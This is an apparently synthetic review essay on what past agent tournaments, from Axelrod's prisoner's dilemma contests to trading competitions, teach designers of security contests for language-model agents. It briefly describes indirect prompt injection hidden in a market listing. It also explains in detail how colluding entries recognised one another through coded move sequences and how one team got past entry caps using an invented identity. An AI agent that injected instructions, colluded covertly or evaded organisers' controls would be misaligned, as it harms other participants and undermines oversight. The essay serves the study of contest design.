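# Lessons from past autonomous agent tournaments for multi-agent security competitions

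## What an agent tournament measures and how it can mislead

An autonomous agent tournament is a contest between computer programs, called agents, that make their own decisions once play begins. An entrant is a person or team that submits one or more agents, and an agent's field is the set of agents it meets during the contest. Organisers may run a round robin, in which every agent meets every other agent, or they may put all the agents into a shared market, where each bid shifts the prices the others face. A scoring rule converts what the agents did, such as earning money or keeping secrets, into points and a ranking. Researchers have run such contests since about 1980 to learn how programs cooperate, trade, negotiate, attack and defend.

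*Multiagent Competitions and Research* (Stone, 2003) distinguishes competitions in which judges score each program independently from those in which agents play one another. The time a program takes to solve a planning puzzle doesn't depend on who else enters, but a trading agent earns part of its profit from its rivals' errors, so its result could change with different rivals. A tournament result therefore depends partly on the winner and partly on which opponents entered. Separating the two now matters in practice because *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan by the British research funding agency ARIA, includes an arena with prize money in which AI agents negotiate with one another.

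### Security between agents with different owners

Most agents in the newest contests are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) chooses actions such as sending messages, making offers, making payments or calling other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

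Prompt injection is text placed where a language-model agent will read it, meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Because the model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as text, an attacker can try to pass off their own text as the owner's instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls an injection direct if it comes straight from a user in conversation, and indirect if it sits in a document the agent opens while working. In a market, a seller could hide an injection in the description of its goods. A red team consists of participants whose task is to make other agents or the system fail, by prompt injection or any other means.

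Multi-agent security is the security of systems in which agents with different owners interact. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also include teams of agents that work for a single owner, but divided ownership is the reason a tournament suits the subject. Owners may want opposite things, and none of them can inspect, correct or switch off everyone's agents.

Testing each agent thoroughly before letting it in is not enough to secure such a system, partly for a mathematical reason. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input when they run alone and still form an unsafe pair. Suppose one agent reads a company's mail and writes summaries but has no access to money, while another pays whatever the summaries list as due but never reads mail. A fraudulent letter can't cause a theft through either agent alone, but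 it can through the two together. The same paper shows that the whole system can be analyzed as a single larger agent. When the agents belong to several owners, though, no single owner has the whole system to analyze, and the agents in it may change from day to day.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that delegate parts of a task to subordinate agents, also provides experimental evidence. It counts cases in which an agent answers a question correctly on its own but gives the attacker's wrong answer after receiving a forged record. With subordinate agents of the same tier, the counts in three sets of trials were 0 of 180, 1 of 180 and 11 of 540. With weaker ones, they were 20 of 180, 44 of 180 and 553 of 900. Testing each agent in isolation would have missed all of these errors, because the paper counts only cases where the agent answers correctly in isolation.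 However, the experiment concerned delegation inside one system and does not directly measure what happens between agents with rival owners.

A failure in a group of agents may come from a single agent rather than from their interaction. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend removing the connection between the agents and running the test again. If the failure persists unchanged, it came from a single agent. If it becomes rarer or milder, interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents had produced it. This procedure doesn't work for collusion, because an agent cannot collude without a partner. Yang and colleagues argue that researchers studying collusion have to keep the connection in place and compare cases that share it.

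### How one extra entry changes the winner

A small invented game shows how much a ranking depends on which agents compete. Agents meet in pairs to exchange goods, and each follows one of three strategies. Bluff overstates the quality of its goods. Check pays for an inspection before every exchange and collects compensation when the goods are bad. Trust skips the inspection and saves the fee. Each entry in the table is the row strategy's score minus the column strategy's score when the two meet.

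| | against Bluff | against Check | against Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bluff** | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| **Check** | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Trust** | −3 | +2 | 0 |

In a game with three agents, Bluff exploits Trust, Check catches Bluff, and Trust outearns Check because it skips the inspection fee. A round robin would add up each agent's points across these matchups.

| Field | Each Bluff agent | Each Check agent | Each Trust agent | Winner |
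|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent of each kind | +1 | 0 | −1 | Bluff |
| The same, plus a second Check agent | −1 | 0 | +1 | Trust |
| The same, plus a second Bluff agent | +1 | +2 | −4 | Check |

Each later row of the second table adds one agent, and each addition puts a different strategy first, even though the existing agents behave as before. Someone who saw only the first contest might conclude that bluffing works, and someone who saw only the last might conclude that inspection does, but each result depends on the other entrants as well as the winner.

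Cycles of this kind occur in practice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a similar cycle among agents trained for two-against-two matches. A won or drew against B in 59.7% of games, B against C in 71.1%, and C against A in 65.3%. These figures are weaker evidence because they count draws along with wins.

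Many rankings hide such circles. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player $i$ one number $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which each player beats the next. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even chance for every pairing, although one side always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that an owner can inflate an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. The second Check agent inflated Trust's rating this way in the table above.

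Game theory offers a standard that does not depend on which agents entered or how many of each there were. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the usual definitions. A pure strategy is one fixed way of playing, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and a best response is a strategy that earns the highest payoff against given opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs.

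In the example, no pure strategy is stable when both players use it, because the best response to Bluff is Check, to Check is Trust, and to Trust is Bluff. A mixture can be stable. If an opponent plays Bluff, Check and Trust with probabilities $b$, $c$ and $t$, then Bluff earns $3t - 2c$ on average, Check earns $2b - 2t$, and Trust earns $2c - 3b$. All three averages are zero when $b = t = 2/7$ and $c = 3/7$. A player facing that mixture cannot gain by switching, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

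Balduzzi and colleagues rate each agent by its score against the equilibrium mixture instead of against the actual field. All three strategies then score zero, which is right because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Adding a second copy of Check doesn't change the ratings, because the two copies split Check's 3/7 share of the mixture. The method covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Markets are seldom like that, since both parties can profit from a trade. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also resists copies and works for games with any number of players and partly shared interests.

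Nobody can write out the payoff table for a real contest in advance, but researchers can estimate it by simulating many mixes of strategies and then look for the mixes that are stable. This procedure is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman and colleagues note that the estimated game usually contains only some of the possible strategies, and that the simulator is only a model of the situation being studied. In the example, if no entrant had thought of inspecting the goods, the analysis would have included only Bluff and Trust, and bluffing would have appeared unbeatable.

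### Quirks, collusion and overfitting

A contest can also mislead because of what entrants do to win it. A contest might, for example, have twenty agents trade sacks of grain in a market for ten simulated days and rank them by the coins they hold at the end.

An arena quirk is a feature of the simulator or rules that gives an agent an advantage it would not have in the situation being modelled. Suppose that on each sale the grain simulator rounds the seller's receipts up to the next whole coin and the buyer's payment down. An agent that splits a ten-coin sack into a hundred sales, each worth a tenth of a coin, collects a hundred coins, and its customers pay nothing. That agent may well win, but we would learn nothing about trading grain from its win, because no real market pays out money that nobody has paid in.

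Collusion is coordination between agents that raises their scores at the expense of others or of the contest's purpose. In the grain market, one entrant might submit five agents and have four of them sell everything to the fifth for a coin a sack. The four would finish last and the fifth would finish first without making a good deal with any other entrant's agent. Entries that an owner runs to help a main entry are called sock puppets, or Sybils in computer security. Agents with different owners can also collude, for example by all refusing to sell below a certain price. Whether that spoils the contest depends on its purpose. Price-fixing is a hazard of real markets, so an organiser studying it would want it to appear.

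Overfitting means tuning an agent to particular rules, scenarios or opponents so that it does worse when they change. For example, if every rival in the practice rounds stops bidding at 12 coins a sack, an entrant might set an agent to bid 13 at once, every time. If new rivals in the final stop at 9, the agent overpays for each sack it buys.

Scoring can encourage overfitting. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who submit a series of models, each built to take the top Elo rating on a set of test questions. Each model had a level in each of several skills. Over 32 trials, successive models grew more specialised because average performance rises fastest when a developer improves the skill that the questions test most. Adding new questions chosen for how well they separated the models made them specialise further,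 while ratings computed at an equilibrium preserved the variety. The simulation used invented skills, and it shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how strongly real developers respond to it.

People tend to conclude too much from even an honest win. Stone, who had entered and organised competitions, warns that if agent A beats agent B, it does not follow that every technique in A is better than its equivalent in B. Two agents usually differ in dozens of ways. He followed wins with controlled experiments, such as playing the same agent with a technique switched on and then off.

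### Three tests of transfer

A finding transfers if it still holds against different opponents, under changed rules, or outside the tournament. It can hold in one of these cases and fail in another.

**Does it hold against a different field?** In the example, "bluffing wins" fails this test because adding one more Check agent overturns it. *Melting Pot 2.0*, a 2022 evaluation suite for groups of learning agents, builds this test into its design. Developers may train their agents in the simulated environment without limit, but the evaluation mixes them with agents they did not encounter in training. The environment stays the same, so a drop in performance points to the unfamiliar agents. Organisers of ordinary tournaments can get part of this benefit by entering a baseline agent, a simple agent of their own that stays the same every time. In defence contests, the equivalent is a reference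 attack, which the organisers supply and use to score every defence, whatever the other entrants do. A fixed opponent makes results comparable from year to year, though entrants can overfit to it as they can to any other opponent.

**Does it hold under changed rules?** If inspection is free in the example, Check and Trust tie when they meet. With one agent of each kind, Check then wins with +2, ahead of Bluff with +1 and Trust with −3, and two players who both use Check are in equilibrium. The success of bluffing therefore depended on how much the organiser charged for an inspection. Correcting the rounding error in the grain market would likewise remove the advantage of the agent that exploited it. Stone recommends changing the rules gradually from year to year, mainly so that newcomers can catch up with established teams. Such changes also expose solutions that fitted only the old rules.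 A held-out scenario, a test case that entrants do not see before they submit, serves a similar purpose within a single contest.

Whether a tournament's results hold outside the tournament is the hardest question to check. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between what evaluators test before deployment and what happens afterwards. Harmful patterns between agents often take many rounds to develop. Agents adapt to one another, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and the number of possible situations multiplies with each agent added. Evaluators therefore simplify their tests, which may leave out the conditions that cause harm.

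Tournaments also differ from many deployments in who is in charge. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A tournament is nearly always the second kind. The organiser registers entrants, keeps the logs and can disqualify cheats. A defence that relies on those powers may also work in a marketplace whose operator has them, but there is little reason to expect it to work on the open internet. Data on real agent failures would settle where such a defence works, but Reid and colleagues find that these data remain scarce because organisations tend to discover failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them.

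## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments, 1980 to 2005: cooperation, then collusion

The best-known agent tournaments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more than cooperating whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. In the iterated version, the same pair plays many rounds, and each player can respond to the other's earlier moves.

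### Axelrod's two tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know how to play the iterated game well but found little practical advice in the existing research. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes how he asked game theorists to send him programs to play it. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. He ran a round robin in which each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Every match lasted 200 moves, so two programs that always cooperated scored 600 points each and two that always defected scored 200 each.

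Tit for Tat won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the simplest program in the contest.

Axelrod then invited entries for a second tournament and received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reports that he gave entrants the full table of scores from the first tournament and his explanation of why programs had succeeded or failed. He also announced a 0.346% chance that a match would end after any given move, so that players wouldn't know which move was the last. If they knew, they would have no reason to cooperate on it, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. That would remove the reason to cooperate on the move before, and so on back to the start.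 In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Anatol Rapoport sent in Tit for Tat again, and it won again.

In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) stresses that entrants in the second tournament could build the lessons of the first into their programs. He took this as a reason to trust the second result more. But it also makes Tit for Tat's second win less independent of its first, because people who had read that it won tended to write programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

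Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Its total score came from good results in many matches. In the first tournament, the top eight programs, and none of the others, were "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few moves. Nice programs scored about 600 points against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the rest, especially against two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers.

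The more important kingmaker, DOWNING, estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then made the choice it expected to earn the most points. It initially assumed that its opponent wouldn't respond at all, so it defected on its first two moves. Tit for Tat punished each defection once and rewarded each return to cooperation, so DOWNING learned that cooperating earned it more points. Tit for Tat averaged 597 points against DOWNING, while FRIEDMAN, a nice program that never cooperated again once its opponent defected, averaged 207.

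A match against JOSS shows Tit for Tat's weakness. Like Tit for Tat, JOSS copied its opponent's last move, but it defected 10% of the time after the opponent cooperated. JOSS first defected unprovoked on the sixth move. Tit for Tat retaliated on the seventh, JOSS retaliated on the eighth, and the two continued to alternate defections. After a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both defected for the rest of the match, which ended 236 to 241. Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. He had sent that program to entrants as a sample, but nobody submitted it.

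### How far Tit for Tat's success transferred

Axelrod concluded that Tit for Tat won because it was nice, retaliated, forgave, did not try to outscore its opponent, and was simple. Later researchers have tested these conclusions by changing the rules and the mix of competing strategies.

Rapoport and colleagues reused the scores from the first tournament in a new format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30.0%. The finals were mostly between nice programs, so Tit for Tat's good result against DOWNING no longer counted. In a round robin of just the eight nice programs, it tied for last place. Rapoport and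 colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, which put Tit for Tat at the bottom. This ranking is weaker evidence against Tit for Tat, since a player in this game can score very well without beating anybody.

The entrants' original code for the second tournament survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the Fortran programs running again and replayed the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of Tit for Tat that could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so a different program could easily have won Axelrod's single run. The program that originally came second fell to twelfth, perhaps because of a bug that let its count of the opponent's cooperative moves carry over from one match to the next.

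Knight and colleagues then added newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit for Tat won 85% of the possible tournaments with one extra entrant, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Most of the field in these tournaments, though, still consisted of programs from 1980, which cooperated on 75% of their moves. When all 209 newcomers joined, Borufsen's program placed highest among the original entries, at 16th, and Tit for Tat finished below it. Strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning took most of the top 15 places.

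Tit for Tat also suffered from noise, a small chance that a program's move is switched from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Two copies of Tit for Tat respond to an accidental defection just as Tit for Tat and JOSS responded to a deliberate one. With a 1% chance of error and only the original entries, Tit for Tat finished outside the top ten, behind Borufsen's program. Knight and colleagues concede that this test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who would probably have prepared for noise if the rules had mentioned it.

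Knight and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments. That study also found that successful strategies reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and that they become more generous when noise can alter moves. It supports niceness only when there is no noise or when matches are long. It contradicts Axelrod on the other two properties, since the strongest strategies were a little envious of their opponents' scores and were often complicated. They also adjusted how much they cooperated to suit the other strategies in the field. Reciprocity with some forgiveness therefore transfers to new fields, although Tit for Tat's first place does not.

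It is less clear whether the advice holds outside a tournament. Axelrod applied it to trade barriers, arms races and favours between senators, but in those settings people can make threats, build reputations and form alliances, all of which his rules excluded. Even so, researchers at MIT later modelled a contest between language-model agents on his format.

### The 2004 contest

Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, organised a twentieth-anniversary competition with Paul Darwen and Xin Yao. It attracted 223 entries. The organisers ran one league under standard rules and another with noise and, unlike Axelrod, let entrants submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton took the top three places. In its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university said openly that the team's agents had won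 by colluding.

Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that 60 of the entries came from Southampton. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), the Southampton team's own paper, puts the number at 112, in four teams of 28, which would be just over half the field.

The programs had no way to communicate except through their moves. Each therefore opened every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever its opponent did. The sequence worked as a password. A team had one password for its leader and another for its ordinary members, the helpers, and every program in the team knew both. Once the opening was over, each program compared its opponent's moves with the two passwords and chose one of these responses:

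- A helper that recognised the leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a move and the helper got nothing.
- Two helpers that recognised each other both cooperated.
- A helper that recognised neither password defected until the end, which held most outsiders to about 1 point a move.
- The leader, on meeting an outsider, cooperated twice to repair any damage from the opening and then played Tit for Tat.

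Helpers also kept checking opponents they had identified as fellow helpers. If one defected more often than noise could explain, the helper treated it as an outsider and defected too. An outsider could still have exploited helpers by giving the leader's password, but it had almost no opportunity to learn that password because each pair of programs met only once and helpers never played it themselves.

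A simplified example shows what helpers are worth. Suppose 100 programs enter and each plays 100 matches, one of them against its own copy. There is no noise, the opening moves are too few to matter, and all outsiders cooperate with one another and with the leader. If the leader has $m$ helpers, it gets 5 points a move in $m$ of its matches and 3 in the others, while an outsider gets 1 in $m$ of its matches and 3 in the others:

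$$\text{leader} = \frac{5m + 3(100 - m)}{100} = 3 + \frac{2m}{100}, \qquad \text{outsider} = \frac{m + 3(100 - m)}{100} = 3 - \frac{2m}{100}.$$

| Helpers | Leader's average per move | Each outsider's average | Each helper's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 3.40 | 2.60 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Each helper raises the leader's average by 0.02 points and lowers each outsider's by the same amount, so enough helpers can make up for bad play by the leader. If the leader scored only 2.5 points a move against outsiders, while outsiders scored 3 against one another, 12 helpers would still put the leader in first place, with an average of 2.80 to the outsiders' 2.76.

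The real scores followed the same pattern. In the league without noise, Southampton's best leader scored 117,057 points, while the best program outside any team, GRIM, scored 100,611. GRIM was a standard entry that works like FRIEDMAN and never forgives a defection. Unforgiving programs had done worst among the nice entries in 1980, but Southampton's helpers defected against outsiders until the end of the match, and a program scores more against such opponents by giving up on cooperation at once.

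### Passwords that survive noise

Noise makes the passwords unreliable. Let $L$ be the number of moves in a password and $\gamma$ the chance that any one move goes wrong. An outsider's opening may match one of the team's two passwords by accident, and among the $2^L$ possible openings a program correctly identifies an outsider with probability

$$P_d = 1 - \frac{2}{2^L}.$$

Two teammates recognise each other only if both play their passwords without an error, which has probability

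$$P_r = (1 - \gamma)^{2L}.$$

A longer password keeps out more impostors but is more likely to be corrupted by noise. Rogers and colleagues found that about seven moves worked best without noise, because a shorter password let in too many impostors and a longer one left the leader fewer moves for collecting points. With one move in ten going wrong, teammates using a seven-move password would recognise each other only 23% of the time. The best length fell to three moves, and recognition still failed almost half the time.

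The team realised that engineers had already solved this problem for noisy telephone and radio links. An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can work out the original even if some symbols arrive wrong. Southampton's programs translated a short password into a longer series of moves and decoded what they saw from the other side. In 2004 they used a Hamming code, which turns four symbols into seven moves and can correct one error. For a second contest in 2005 they switched to a code of the Bose–Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem (BCH) family, which turns five symbols into 15 moves and can correct three. Two teammates then recognise each other if neither side makes more than three errors:

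$$P_r = \left[\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{15}{k} \gamma^k (1-\gamma)^{15-k}\right]^2 .$$

| Password, with one move in ten going wrong | Moves used | Correctly identifies an outsider | Teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols, no correction | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Seven symbols, no correction | 7 | 98% | 23% |
| Hamming code | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| BCH code | 15 | 94% | 89% |

Rogers and colleagues tested the BCH version against 18 standard strategies. Without helpers, Tit for Tat came only sixth in this noisy field. A leader that played Tit for Tat against outsiders had the highest average score once it had two helpers. A team member won 48% of the tournaments with one helper and 96% with four.

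Noise even improved the helpers' own results. Outsiders repeatedly fell into cycles of retaliation after accidental defections, while teammates who had recognised one another ignored these accidents and kept cooperating. In a team of five, members earned an average of 2.35 points per move, while the best outsider earned 2.22.

### Rival teams and disputed rules

Others had thought of this before Southampton. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu had described master and slave strategies in 1993, and Wolfgang Slany of the Technical University of Graz had entered a team of colluding programs in a competition in 1988. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe how they revived that team for 2004 as the CosaNostra, with a leader called the Godfather and helpers called Hitmen. Its password differed from Southampton's in that the Godfather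 repeated a short exchange of signals throughout the match and used two of the signals to tell the Hitman how long to wait for the next exchange. An impostor that got through the first exchange by luck would probably fail a later one.

Slany and Kienreich also submitted an Emperor with 11,110 numbered clones. By their account, the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies, and Kendall had suggested in a May 2004 email that large groups would be acceptable. The organisers admitted only the Emperor and one clone, and Slany and Kienreich write that they never understood why. They calculate that another 100 helpers would have been enough to win. Over matches averaging 200 moves, each helper gives its leader 1,000 points and every outsider 200, so the Godfather would have risen from 96,291 points to 196,291, and Southampton's best leader from 117,057 to only 137,057.

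Both teams had used the same trick, so the dispute was about the organisers letting one of them use it on a far larger scale. Kendall told Grossman that the rules did not forbid what Southampton did. For 2005 the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution. Many more researchers had entered teams by then, and three teams had members among the top four in the league without noise. The Godfather won that league with 20 Hitmen. Southampton won the noisy league by 5%, and Rogers and colleagues credit its better code, since rival teams that had done well without noise did poorly with it. Having helpers was thus still an advantage in a new field and under a much tighter limit on entries.

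A cap works only if the organisers know who owns each entry. Slany and Kienreich had tested this in 2004 by submitting further colluding programs under the name of an invented student in Timișoara, Constantin Ionescu. They used a free Romanian email account and put deliberate spelling mistakes in the message, and the organisers apparently suspected nothing. One of these programs came fifth in the 2005 league without noise. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a later hacking contest between machines, took precautions against sock puppets.

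Another possible remedy is to change the format. Other researchers proposed running repeated round robins and eliminating low scorers after each one. They expected helpers to go first, leaving their leader without support. This had some effect in tournaments without noise. With noise, helpers score well, and Rogers and colleagues found that the remedy could backfire. When they repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, a leader with two or more helpers won every time. Removing the program with the lowest score in just the latest round was more effective, but a team of five still won 55% of those contests.

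### Detecting collusion from moves alone

Organisers might instead look for collusion in the record of play. Slany and Kienreich tried this in 2005, after their honest entry, OmegaTitForTat, came a close second to a program called APavlov in a league that allowed only one entry per team. Two of the lowest-scoring programs seemed to let APavlov exploit them after a particular exchange of opening moves, while treating ordinary Tit for Tat much more harshly, which suggested that they were there to help APavlov. But the same two programs also gave in to OmegaTitForTat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged that. Both leading programs made occasional peace offers to end cycles of retaliation, and those offers had probably triggered the behaviour by chance.

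They also prove that no general method can detect collusion from source code. They define two programs as colluding if, after $i$ opening moves, one defects for the next $j$ moves while the other cooperates throughout. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program $M$, one can write a player that first runs $M$ and, if $M$ stops, plays the colluding leader's moves. If its partner always cooperates, the two collude only if $M$ stops. A perfect collusion detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, contradicting Turing's result.

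Organisers can get around the theorem by limiting computing time and running the two programs to see whether they behave this way. The false alarm over APavlov is a more serious difficulty, because a full record of the moves showed one program exploiting another but couldn't show whether anyone had planned it.

OmegaTitForTat later came third among 272 strategies in the largest noise-free tournament that Knight and colleagues ran, and was the highest-placed strategy designed by hand. They used a library version with the same two settings as the code that Slany and Kienreich published. The 2004 contest therefore produced a strong individual strategy, although its ranking placed OmegaTitForTat behind three Southampton leaders that played plain Tit for Tat or something similar against outsiders.

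### Did collusion spoil the experiment?

Kendall acknowledged to Grossman that, with multiple entries allowed, it was hard to tell whether Southampton's approach would beat Tit for Tat in the original contest. Readers of the blog Crooked Timber were blunter when Bertram (2004) reported the result there in *Iterated PD*. Patri Friedman replied that the team had merely exploited free entry. He wrote that soldiers and martyrs may also sacrifice themselves for a group, but that an extra program, unlike a soldier, took no resources to produce. John Quiggin pointed out that the team as a whole had done badly. In the example with 20 helpers above, the leader and its helpers average 1.49 points a move, far below the outsiders' 2.60, which counts as a victory only under a rule that rewards the single highest score.

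In *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that helpers have no reason to take part. He imagined a rebel helper that recognised the leader's password, defected against the leader, and played Tit for Tat with everyone else. The rebel would outscore loyal helpers. If successful strategies spread and poor ones died out, the loyal helpers would disappear and their leader would lose its advantage. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, had told Grossman that early results suggested colluders would take over a population once there were enough of them. But the 2007 paper lists the search for evolutionarily stable strategies as future work. Its repeated tournaments didn't test Shalizi's objection, because they only copied or removed existing programs and never introduced a rebel.

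Slany and Kienreich argue that collusion is worth modelling because companies fix prices, criminal organisations demand sacrifices from their members, and people generally treat members of their own group differently from strangers. Axelrod's rules had left all of this out. One of Bertram's readers similarly argued that life often rewards whoever comes first, which gives groups a reason to sacrifice some members for others.

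Much of this disagreement depends on who owns the helpers and what they need in order to take part. Shalizi's argument is convincing for agents with separate owners, because each owner would gain by rebelling. It does not apply to sock puppets, which will not rebel because their owner wrote them to lose and collects whatever the leader wins. Friedman's argument holds if every extra entrant in the real setting needs food, wages or a deposit, since helpers could then achieve less than they did in the tournament, but if a new identity is as easy to get as Constantin Ionescu's email account was, the tournament modelled the situation fairly well.

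## Trading agent tournaments, 1990 to 2011: loopholes in market rules

In tournaments that simulated markets, a single agent could gain a large advantage by noticing how the rules set prices or when an auction would close, whereas Southampton needed dozens of helper programs to win at the prisoner's dilemma. Rivals soon copied whatever worked, and two of these market contests turned into races in which many agents lost money.

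### Waiting while others bargain

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, began a series of trading tournaments in March 1990. Programs played buyers and sellers in a double auction, a market in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when the two sides agree. The entrants' manual, the Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), gives the New York Stock Exchange as an example. In each turn, all programs could first post a bid or an asking price, and then the holders of the highest bid and the lowest asking price could accept each other's offers. Entrants received prize money in proportion to their programs' trading profits.

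The winning program, KAPLAN, was named after its author. It spent most of its time waiting while other programs bid. If buyers have raised their bids from 60 to 78 and sellers have lowered their asking prices from 100 to 80, a program that has stayed silent can now buy at 80. Bidding from the start would have added to the competition among buyers and perhaps pushed the price up. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls KAPLAN a parasite because it relied on other programs to find a stable price and then bid at the last minute, a practice known as sniping. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes the runner-up as remarkably similar.

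The organisers, Miller, Palmer and Rust, report that trades usually settled near the price at which supply equals demand, and that the market achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. Programs that used statistical forecasts or learning algorithms earned less than the simple rule. *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*, by Rust, Miller and Palmer, later compared 30 programs and found that the rule did well across a wide range of trading environments. It can't do well against every set of opponents, though, because waiting is profitable only while somebody else is bargaining. If every program held back, there would be no stable price to exploit.

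### Late bidding in the travel game

The Trading Agent Competition, or TAC, began in 2000 with a game about travel agents. Eight agents played at a time, each arranging trips to Boston for eight clients. They bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 auctions that ran at once for fifteen minutes. A complete trip was worth $1,000, minus $100 for each day by which it missed the client's preferred dates, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. An incomplete trip was worth nothing. An agent's score was the value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

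Flights were unlimited, and their prices were as likely to fall as to rise, so on average an agent lost nothing by waiting to buy. Hotel rooms were scarce. Each of two hotels had sixteen rooms a night, which went to the sixteen highest bids, and every winner paid the sixteenth-highest bid. These auctions normally closed when the game ended. *The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) explains that most agents therefore held back until the final moments. Because they had revealed almost nothing about their clients' wishes before then, nobody could predict the closing prices.

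Some agents also found that they did better by bidding about $1,000 for a room. Suppose an agent has spent $600 on a client's flights. Without a room, it loses the $600. If it gets a room for $900, it has spent $1,500 and receives $1,000 for the trip, so it loses only $500. When few agents bid this way, they always got their rooms and paid far less than they had bid, because someone else's low bid set the price. A single agent with eight clients could not fill sixteen rooms, but two such agents could, and then the sixteenth-highest bid, which set the price, might itself be $1,000.

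Stone, who helped design the winning agent, ATTac, reports that the share of agents bidding high for hotel rooms rose from 14% in the qualifying round to 58% by the finals. High bidding had worked in the qualifying round, but once most agents adopted it, hotel prices rose sharply at the end of games and many agents finished with negative scores. The best agents in the final still bid aggressively for rooms, but they also spread their risk and tried to avoid the most popular nights.

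The same change hurt T1, a Swedish agent whose designers had set many parameters by hand after watching earlier games. The market in the final was so different that these settings, overfitted to the qualifying round, no longer suited it. T1's team had also registered several agents to find out whether the rules favoured collusion. The rules did favour it, because every agent had unlimited credit, so one agent could sell event tickets at enormous prices to a partner that was losing money on purpose. The organisers eventually banned this.

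The organizers tried from the beginning to prevent late bidding, with a rule that a hotel auction could close early after a random period without bids. UATrader, from the University of Arizona, got around this rule by submitting dummy bids at fixed intervals to keep the auctions open, then making its serious bids in the last two minutes.

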